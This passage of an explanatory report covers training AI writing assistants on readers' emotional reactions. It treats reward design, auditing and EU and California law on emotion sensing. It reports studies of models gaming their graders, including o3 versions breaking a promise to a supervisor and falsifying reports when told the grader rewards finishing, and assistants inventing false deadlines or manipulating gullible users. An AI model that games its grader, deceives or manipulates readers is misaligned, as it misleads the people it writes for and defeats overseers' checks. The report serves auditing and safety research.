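Wachi and colleagues' remedy is to search less greedily. For example, the operator could choose at random from the more arousing half of the drafts that pass. If 1 percent of the passing drafts are bad, the operator will choose a bad one at most 2 percent of the time, however many drafts there are. This gives up some arousal, and removing the bad drafts would still require a better prediction of endorsement.

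### Waiting for later ratings

To get better data, the operator could send out letters, wait two weeks, tell readers the facts, and train the model on what they say afterward. The operator would have to record which draft each reader saw and would need many readers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 comparisons to train on each task in its experiments with simulated customers. If 10 percent of donors reply, getting 10,000 answers would take 100,000 letters.

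Some of those letters would need to contain false deadlines, or the reward model would have no examples of how people feel about them afterwards. A charity shouldn't experiment on its donors like that. A paid panel could agree in advance to read letters that may be deceptive, but its members would be more suspicious than ordinary donors and wouldn't be risking their own money.

The assistant can also change during the delay. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers retrain the reward model on the assistant's latest outputs. By the time the reward model stops overrating one kind of text, the assistant has shifted to another kind that the reward model overrates. With a two-week wait in every round, the ratings may apply to an outdated version of the assistant unless the operator pauses training until they arrive.

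### Simulating what happens next

Liang and colleagues argue that ratings at the end of a conversation go wrong because they depend on what the person expects to happen, which the assistant can influence. For example, a shopper who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution is satisfied until it arrives. Their method, hindsight simulation, avoids waiting for the real outcome by showing raters a plausible one before asking for a rating.

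1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one or leaves.
3. A language model acting as a world model generates the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement.
4. The customer then rates the assistant, and the ratings train it.

In a test of the result, 200 people each shopped with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings with hindsight. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

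| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

This is the best evidence that training can close the gap between first impressions and later ones. People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, so an operator relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Ratings of the worse assistant fell as soon as people learned the facts. For deceptive texts, learning the facts may therefore matter more than the two-week wait, and an operator could save time by revealing them straight away.

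In a version for the charity, a simulated donor would read the letter and decide whether to give. A separate model, given the charity's records but not the letter, would then simulate what became of the money. The result might be, for instance, that gifts arriving the next morning did just as much good. Liang and colleagues stress that the outcome must not depend on what the assistant said, so that the assistant can't raise its score by distorting the forecast. If the outcome model were given the letter, the deadline might lead it to simulate an outcome in which late gifts had come too late.

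That separation is harder when the outcome is a feeling. A television's resolution is a fixed fact, but a text can change the preferences by which its reader later judges it, so nobody can simulate that judgement without considering the text. The story about the dying parent also has hardly any hidden facts for hindsight to reveal. A language model asked how the story's reader will feel in a week would be guessing, and training on its guesses would bring back all the problems of simulated readers. Hindsight simulation is therefore promising for training against false claims, but much less so for deciding whether a sad ending was worth the sadness it caused.

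### Reward models built from conversation

Readers also disagree about what they endorse, and many haven't thought about it before someone asks. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) build a separate reward model for each person from a conversation that helps that person work out their opinion.

1. The person sees a few varied examples of behaviour and explains whether each one is, say, respectful.
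2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person responds, and can go back and revise their earlier answers.
4. The system shows the example it is least sure about and asks for another explanation.
5. The whole conversation becomes the instructions for a language model that judges new examples on the person's behalf.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples on a grid behaved respectfully towards others. The personal reward models matched people's judgements with 68 percent accuracy, while a similar system without the reflective conversation reached 59 percent. In the other study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should endanger, and the accuracies were 65 percent with the conversation and 53 percent without it.

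Whether people need separate models depends on how much they disagree. For judgements of respect, a single network trained on everyone's answers did no better than chance. For judgements about the car, where people agreed more, a pooled network reached 77 percent, well above the personal models, though it had 30 examples from each person while the conversations used about six. People probably agree more about false deadlines than about melodrama, so an operator could use one shared model to reject deceptive letters and personal models to recommend stories.

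The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average, far too long for someone opening a fundraising letter but feasible for a paid panel. They also influenced the answers, as several participants changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, but an operator that chose the suggestions could steer people towards approving of its letters. Personal models add another risk because an assistant that knows what each reader endorses can also find the readers who endorse too easily, as the simulated therapist did with gullible users.

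A checker with 68 percent accuracy is also too unreliable to enforce a minimum standard. If it is right 68 percent of the time about both honest and exploitative drafts, and 20 of 100 drafts are exploitative, it will on average pass 6.4 of the exploitative drafts and 54.4 of the 80 honest ones. About 10.5 percent of the drafts that pass are then exploitative. If exploitative drafts are always more arousing than honest ones, an operator that sends the most arousing of 20 passing drafts will send an exploitative one about 89 percent of the time.

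### Written principles and a critic

An operator can also write down which techniques are allowed and have a second model check drafts against the list. For the charity's letters, the list might include these principles.

- Every factual claim, including any deadline, must appear in the charity's records.
- Details that arouse feeling must have something to do with what the gift will pay for.
- A letter about an extreme case must also give the average.

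The critic quotes each sentence that breaks a principle and explains why, and the assistant revises the draft. The operator can stop there or use both drafts as a training pair, with the revision labeled as better. In Constitutional AI, a similar method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model gives feedback on responses and refines them, and the results train a reward model.

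This design comes closest to the view that the writer should choose the aim, because it limits the means without setting a target for feeling. People can also inspect its rules. If the critic wrongly deletes a genuine matching offer, someone can find the principle responsible and fix it, which is much harder with a reward model that only returns a score, such as 0.43.

But the critic needs the charity's records, because a false deadline and a real one can look identical on the page. It also can't tell how the charity chose a story unless someone gives it that history. Some principles require judgement too, and the critic may judge badly when an assistant is being trained to satisfy it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, AI graders that reason before answering do consistently better on validation tests than graders that just answer, but this advantage shrinks and often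 reverses when researchers train a model against them. A critic that catches every bad letter in a test set might therefore miss many of the bad letters an assistant learns to write during training.

### Learning to please the grader

Any model trained on a score may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever anyone else wants. When the grader rewards honesty, such a model looks like an honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

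Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

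| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. A similar gap appeared when the models could falsify reports. The change also seems specific to graders. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use, but it handled conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders much as the early version did.

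The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on invented documents could have changed the models in other ways. Nobody has run the experiment on a writing assistant, but one trained for months against an endorsement model could plausibly learn the same habit. It would leave out false deadlines because the grader penalizes them, and put them back if it concluded that the grader only checks the first page.

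Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training tasks will be enough to prevent this, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's scores gets the same reward as one with good motives. A better grader therefore won't necessarily improve the assistant's motives, but it does mean fewer cases where the highest-scoring letter treats readers unfairly.

### Pairs with equal emotional strength

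A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from accurate labels. In a typical collection of letters, those with false deadlines will provoke stronger emotion than the honest ones, and readers will endorse them less. The model could fit those labels by penalizing strong emotion. It would then give a low score to an honest account of a terrible flood and accept a lie written in a calm tone.

To prevent this, the operator can train on pairs of texts that move readers equally but by different means. These pairs are invented.

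| Fitting means | Unfitting means | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "A donor will match every gift until midnight", when the records show such a donor | The same sentence, when there is no such donor | Only the facts |
| The worst-hit family's kitchen, with the average loss for all families | The same kitchen, with no average | What the reader will infer about other families |
| A dying mother who has been rude to her nurse recognizes her son | A faultless dying mother recognizes a heartless son | Whether the story simplifies people to get tears |

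The mathematics shows why matching works. Reward models usually estimate the probability that text 1 is better than text 2 as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r$ is each text's reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward is $r = \alpha a + \mu m$, where $a$ is arousal and $m$ is how well the means fit the subject. If both texts have the same arousal, then

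$$r_1 - r_2 = \mu(m_1 - m_2).$$

Arousal cancels out, so the model can fit the labels only by learning about the means each text uses. But the operator can't learn anything about $\alpha$ from these pairs, so they also need pairs in which both texts are fair and one is stronger. The writer should label these additional pairs, since they may want either the stronger or the weaker text.

Matching requires accurate measurements. Suppose that deadline letters average 1.8 for arousal and kitchen letters 0.9, and that half the variation in readings within each group is noise. If the operator pairs a deadline letter and a kitchen letter that both measured 1.35, their true levels are probably about 1.58 and 1.13, because a reading far from its group's average is partly noise. The deadline letter is still more arousing, so the reward model can still learn that arousal is bad. Averaging readings over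 a large panel removes most of this error. Measured emotion is useful here for finding texts that are equally strong, and people who know the facts then decide which one is fair.

The operator also has to keep using the pairs after the assistant improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how a checker can get worse because the model it checks has got better. Imagine a perfect detector of false deadlines. The operator grades it by how often it scores a successful letter above a failed one, counting ties as half. If $q$ is the share of failed letters that failed for some other reason, such as dullness, the detector's grade is

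$$1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

A detector that identifies invented deadlines perfectly throughout training scores 0.90 early on, when 20 percent of failures have other causes. Its score falls to 0.52, barely above chance, once the assistant has nearly stopped inventing deadlines and 96 percent of failures have other causes.

The operator may conclude that the detector is broken and retrain it on the latest letters. These contain almost no false deadlines, so the detector loses its ability to recognize them. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, on texts labelled with emotions, an annoyance detector with only eight annoyed examples in its training data scored 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. Keeping examples of the failure in the training data prevented this loss. For the writing assistant, that means including the pairs with false deadlines in every round of training, even when the assistant hasn't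 written a false deadline for months.

Nobody appears to have trained a writing assistant on pairs like these. Some pairs would be hard to label. Most people will agree about the midnight deadline, but carers and literary critics may disagree about the mother. The operator should probably leave out pairs its judges disagree on.

### Sensors that only mark the passage

The most cautious design keeps readers' reactions out of the assistant's training reward, so it can't learn to raise them. A panel reads a draft while wearing wristbands that measure skin response, and software marks the passages where many people reacted strongly compared with their own averages. Because the skin responds late, each mark has to include the sentence or two before the reaction. An editor with the charity's records then looks at each marked passage and decides whether the reaction came from the flood, a misleading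 claim or a confusing sentence.

An editor has to review every draft, so this method suits one letter to 100,000 donors better than a thousand personal ones. It also misses exploitation that doesn't excite anyone. A donor who calmly believes a false deadline may not sweat. To find out how much the sensors miss, the editor could also review some randomly chosen unmarked passages, without knowing which passages were marked. If 10 of 50 marked passages have problems and so do 9 of 50 unmarked ones, the wristbands add very little.

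The editor's work can still help train the assistant. When she replaces a false deadline with the date the family has to leave its shelter, and a new panel reacts just as strongly, the two versions form a matched pair.

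## Auditing a writing assistant, and the law on emotion sensing

An operator that has tuned its assistant on readers' emotions has a commercial reason to believe that readers like the result, so an outside team should check whether they do. The auditors need copies of the model from before and after the tuning, a description of what the operator rewarded, and the records that show whether each letter's claims are true. They could then run an experiment in five steps.

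1. They collect 60 real instructions from charities and give each one to both versions of the model.
2. They assign each reader at random to one letter, without saying which version wrote it.
3. As soon as readers finish, they rate how strongly the letter moved them and say whether they are glad it moved them in that way.
4. A week later, the auditors ask again whether readers are glad.
5. The auditors correct anything false or misleading in the letter and repeat the question. Finally, they explain how the operator trained the model, and ask once more.

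The last step has two parts because readers may object to different things. If fewer readers are glad once they know the facts, the letter misled them. If the number falls only when they hear about the wristbands, they object to the method, and might object even if the letter was honest. Readers of the untuned version should get an equally detailed explanation of how that model was trained.

These invented results show why the timing matters.

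| When the auditors ask | Glad, before tuning | Glad, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| On finishing the letter | 76% | 84% |
| A week later | 75% | 80% |
| After correcting the facts | 75% | 68% |
| After explaining the training | 75% | 65% |

An operator that stopped after a week would report that tuning had improved its letters. The shoppers' ratings in Liang and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern. People also like to be consistent, so someone who has said "glad" twice may say it again out of habit. To measure this effect, the auditors can ask a separate random group only the final question.

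### Checking the letters themselves

Some checks don't need readers. The auditors can generate 300 letters from each version, shuffle them, and have checkers compare every factual claim with the charity's records. The checkers also mark false urgency, such as the invented midnight deadline, and sentences that blame readers for suffering they didn't cause. If they find no false deadlines in 300 letters, the true rate could still be about 1 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is roughly $3/300$). At that rate, a charity that had the assistant write 100,000 individual letters would send about 1,000 false deadlines.

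The auditors should also ask for copies of the model saved at several points during tuning, including one tuned further than the version the operator plans to release. Final endorsement might be 75 percent before tuning, 77 percent a quarter of the way through, 74 percent halfway and 65 percent at release. In that case, tuning helped at first and then went too far, so the operator could release the early copy instead. If the operator won't share these copies but will share its emotion scorer, the auditors can have the model write 1, 10 or 100 drafts per instruction, keep the highest-scoring one, and see whether readers like the chosen drafts less as the number of drafts grows.

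An average can hide harm to a few people, as it did for the gullible users that Williams and colleagues simulated. A story about a dying parent may comfort most readers but distress someone whose mother died last month. The auditors should therefore recruit separate groups of grieving, lonely and young readers. These groups should see only texts that have passed the factual check, and the auditors should stop if early readers become badly upset. Children would also need a parent's consent.

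### How many readers the audit needs

Suppose the auditors want to detect a fall in final endorsement from 75 to 65 percent. The usual formula for the number of readers per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages written as fractions. The auditors accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ 1.96. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80 percent power), which makes $z_{\beta}$ 0.84. Then

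$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1875 + 0.2275)}{0.01} \approx 326.$$

Detecting a fall of only five points, from 75 to 70 percent, would take about 1,250 readers per version.

The formula assumes every answer is independent, but people who read the same letter tend to agree about it. If eight people answer about each letter, and differences between letters account for 5 percent of the variation in answers, the auditors need $1 + 7 \times 0.05 = 1.35$ times as many readers. That means about 440 readers and 55 letters per version, which is why the experiment starts with 60 instructions. If four in ten readers drop out before the last question, the auditors must recruit about 730 per version. If the auditors used only one letter from each version, they would be comparing two letters, and adding readers wouldn't show what either model usually writes.

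### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

With so many measurements, an operator could nearly always find one that improved, so the auditors should publish their criteria before anyone reads a letter.

"No statistically significant fall" in endorsement is a bad criterion, because a small audit would pass almost any model. Suppose 326 people read each version, and 75 percent endorse the old letters and 72 percent the new ones. The difference isn't significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of nearly 10. A better rule is to fail the operator's model unless the audit can rule out a fall of 10 points or more. With 326 readers per version, 72 percent would then just pass and 71 percent would fail.

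Even a model whose tuning did no harm would pass under that rule only about 84 percent of the time. If the auditors applied the rule separately to general, grieving, lonely and young readers, a harmless model would pass all four tests only about half the time. Increasing the sample to 488 readers per version in each group would raise that to about 81 percent, but the audit would then need nearly 4,000 readers, before allowing for dropouts and shared letters.

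For the charity's letters, the full list of failures might be:

- the audit can't rule out a 10-point fall in final endorsement in any of the four groups;
- any of the 300 letters from the tuned model contains an invented deadline;
- sentences that blame the reader are more common after tuning, by more than an agreed margin;
- an earlier copy of the model has clearly higher final endorsement than the one the operator wants to release.

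Statistics can't justify the 10-point limit. It means tolerating almost one extra reader in ten who wishes the letter had not moved them that way. A stricter auditor could choose 5 points, but would then need nearly four times as many readers.

### What existing evaluations measure

The evaluation closest to this audit is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then learned more about it from the chatbot or from a set of cards. The chatbot always had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. They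 then measured changes of opinion and whether people would act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus for a cause.

A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including false urgency and appeals to guilt and fear. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the chatbot given only the goal. The chatbot instructed to manipulate was not significantly more persuasive on policy, but it had an advantage on some measures for investments and supplements.

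Users changed their opinions less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it maligned other people or made users doubt their surroundings. These are exploratory correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. Still, the results support checking letters for manipulative techniques separately from measuring how well they work, because a letter that tried and failed to shame donors into giving would look harmless in a test that counted only donations.

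Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so an audit done with British readers may not apply to Indian ones. The chatbot used manipulative techniques more often when the researchers replaced people with simulated participants, which is a further reason for auditors to use real readers.

The study has a good procedure for telling participants the truth afterwards, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they understood. But they gave their opinions of the chatbot before this procedure. In the audit of a writing assistant, the most important question would come after it.

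DarkBench, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues review, checks single replies for patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. Those patterns matter to someone using a chatbot, but a donor who opens a letter can't ask it a question and may not know that AI was involved. The flood letter could contain none of these patterns and still have a false deadline. PersuSafety, another benchmark in the same review, is somewhat closer because it tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. It could show whether the assistant refuses a charity's request for a fake deadline, but not whether the assistant has learned to add one unasked.

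Google DeepMind's study explicitly leaves out the use of AI to produce manipulative content for someone else to send. Its list of manipulative techniques and the second model that looks for those techniques would still help auditors. But the researchers checked that model on conversations about policy, so auditors would have to check it again on letters.

### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

An audit should also check whether the operator's practices are legal. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on emotion sensing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, amended the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

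The Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text.

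The invented deadline seems to meet most of these conditions. It is deceptive, and it leads a donor to give $50 that she would otherwise have kept or given later. But losing $50 is probably not significant harm. The ban also covers harm to a group, and if 100,000 donors each lost $50, they would lose $5 million in total, but it is unclear from the text whether small losses can be added together. Lawyers could also dispute whether the assistant acted "purposefully" if it learned to invent deadlines without being asked to. An assistant could therefore fail the audit badly without breaking this rule.

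A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again if significant harm is likely. Age can clearly make young readers vulnerable, but grief and loneliness aren't on the list, and whether they count as a social situation is open to argument. The auditors should include grieving and lonely readers in their tests anyway.

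### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data, such as facial images, produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that infers amusement from webcam images of a person's face falls under this definition. Software that predicts a donor's sadness from the text alone doesn't, and neither does a simulated reader, because neither measures a person.

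The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the EU's executive body would apply the definition of emotion recognition. Counting a news presenter's smiles would meet the definition only if the smiles were used to infer a feeling. Detecting pain or fatigue doesn't count, because these are physical states. It would be risky for an operator to rely on saying that its wristbands measure "engagement" rather than emotion, because the draft interprets emotion broadly, lists excitement and satisfaction as examples, and warns against getting around the law by calling an emotion an attitude.

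Behavioural signals are harder to classify. The European Commission mentions keystroke analysis as a possible basis for sorting people biometrically. Chang and colleagues used mouse movements to predict which answers people preferred. Such movements might count as biometric for the same reason if an operator used them to infer feelings.

The draft also cites scientific doubts about emotion recognition. In response, the Act classifies these systems as high-risk wherever it doesn't ban them, which brings extra duties such as human oversight.

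### Who has a right to know

Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally must inform the people exposed to it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than their first exposure. The duty covers children, and it applies even if the company records faces now and analyses them later. One acceptable method is a pop-up before a computer game saying that the game records the player's face to capture emotions. The Commission stresses that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

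The notice need not explain why the company wants to know people's emotions, although data protection law may require that. More importantly for a writing assistant, the duty protects the people whose reactions the system measures, not those who later read the result. If the operator uses a panel's sweat readings to choose which family appears in the charity's letter, it has to tell the panel, but this rule doesn't require anyone to tell the donor.

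Another rule requires companies whose AI systems generate text to mark it in a way that computers can detect. The European Commission says the rule covers rewriting a text's style and meaning, but not correcting its grammar. A donor wouldn't see the mark, which would show only that AI produced the text, not what the operator had rewarded.

### California's two laws

California has addressed brain recordings and workers' emotions in separate laws. The law on brain recordings, SB 1223 of 2024, classified neural data as sensitive personal information (FastDemocracy, *Consumer privacy*, 2024). Consumers can limit how businesses use such information.

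The second is AB 1883, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the statute. The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. The law exempts some aviation, defence and space work that federal rules or contracts govern, and it doesn't prohibit employers from using surveillance tools to ensure safety. A California State Assembly committee analyzed an earlier version that would also have restricted facial recognition and inferences from how people walk.

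The statute defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything inferred from other kinds of data. EEG readings clearly qualify, but sweat readings are a less clear case, because nerves control the sweat glands but a wristband measures the skin. This hardly matters for employers, since the law also bans inferring an emotion from sweat.

### The dates

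EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes the EU's amended timetable. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains which duties the amendments postponed. For California, the table uses the state's usual starting date because AB 1883 doesn't set one.

| Date | Rule that starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | EU bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education |
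| August 2, 2026 | EU duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition |
| December 2, 2026 | EU duty to mark AI-generated text, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| January 1, 2027 | California's ban on inferring employees' emotions |
| December 2, 2027 | EU duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition |

The long wait for the last item is partly due to missing technical standards, which had made compliance harder than expected, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). An audit in early 2027 should therefore treat a missing notice to readers as a breach of the law, and missing high-risk safeguards as work the operator has yet to do.

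### A test panel, a workplace and an e-reader

Suppose an operator in the EU pays 40 members of the public to read drafts while wearing wristbands. The AI Act exempts testing of AI systems that aren't yet on the market, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. But the panel involves both the writing assistant, which may be unreleased, and the software that turns sweat into emotion scores, which the operator has probably bought. An exemption for the assistant doesn't obviously cover the software. The exemption for early testing also excludes tests in real-world conditions, such as sending drafts to actual donors. The closest example in the European Commission's draft is a company that tracks players' faces to learn how to improve a game, and the Commission considers that use high-risk. The operator should therefore tell the panel that it is inferring their emotions. Outside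 auditors can avoid the issue by asking readers how they feel, as in the experiment above, instead of using sensors.

If the charity asks its own employees to wear the wristbands, the EU bans the practice except for medical or safety reasons, and testing a fundraising letter is neither. The text contains no exception for employees who agree. In California, the charity would risk penalties from January. If 40 employees each read five letters and every reading counted as a violation, the maximum would be $100,000. Employers can easily buy such equipment. *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) describes headsets, earbuds and chest straps that measure brain activity, heart rate or sweating at work.

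A writing assistant could also infer an employee's mood from the words of her emails. The EU's definition of emotion recognition doesn't cover this, because words alone aren't biometric data. California's law is broader here, because it covers surveillance tools that collect employees' communications. A graph of how sad a draft sounds should be allowed because it describes the draft, but an employer that used it to judge whether the writer was unhappy could break the law.

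The third case is an e-reader with a camera and a heart-rate sensor that chooses the next chapter of a serial according to the reader's mood. Under the European Commission's draft, a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result, so the e-reader probably would be too. Its maker must tell the reader about the sensing by the time she first uses the device, but the AI Act wouldn't require the maker to disclose that the device uses her mood to keep her reading until 2 a.m. The ban on manipulation probably wouldn't help her, because a lost night's sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. If her school gave her the device for class, the ban on inferring emotions in education would apply instead.

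In California, AB 1883 wouldn't protect someone reading at home, since she isn't at work. If her e-reader came with an EEG headband, the headband's recordings would be sensitive personal information, and she could limit how the company used them. The company generally couldn't charge her more for setting limits, but the California State Assembly's summary of consumers' rights includes an exception for price differences that reasonably reflect the value of the data. A discount for readers who share their brain recordings might be legal under that exception.
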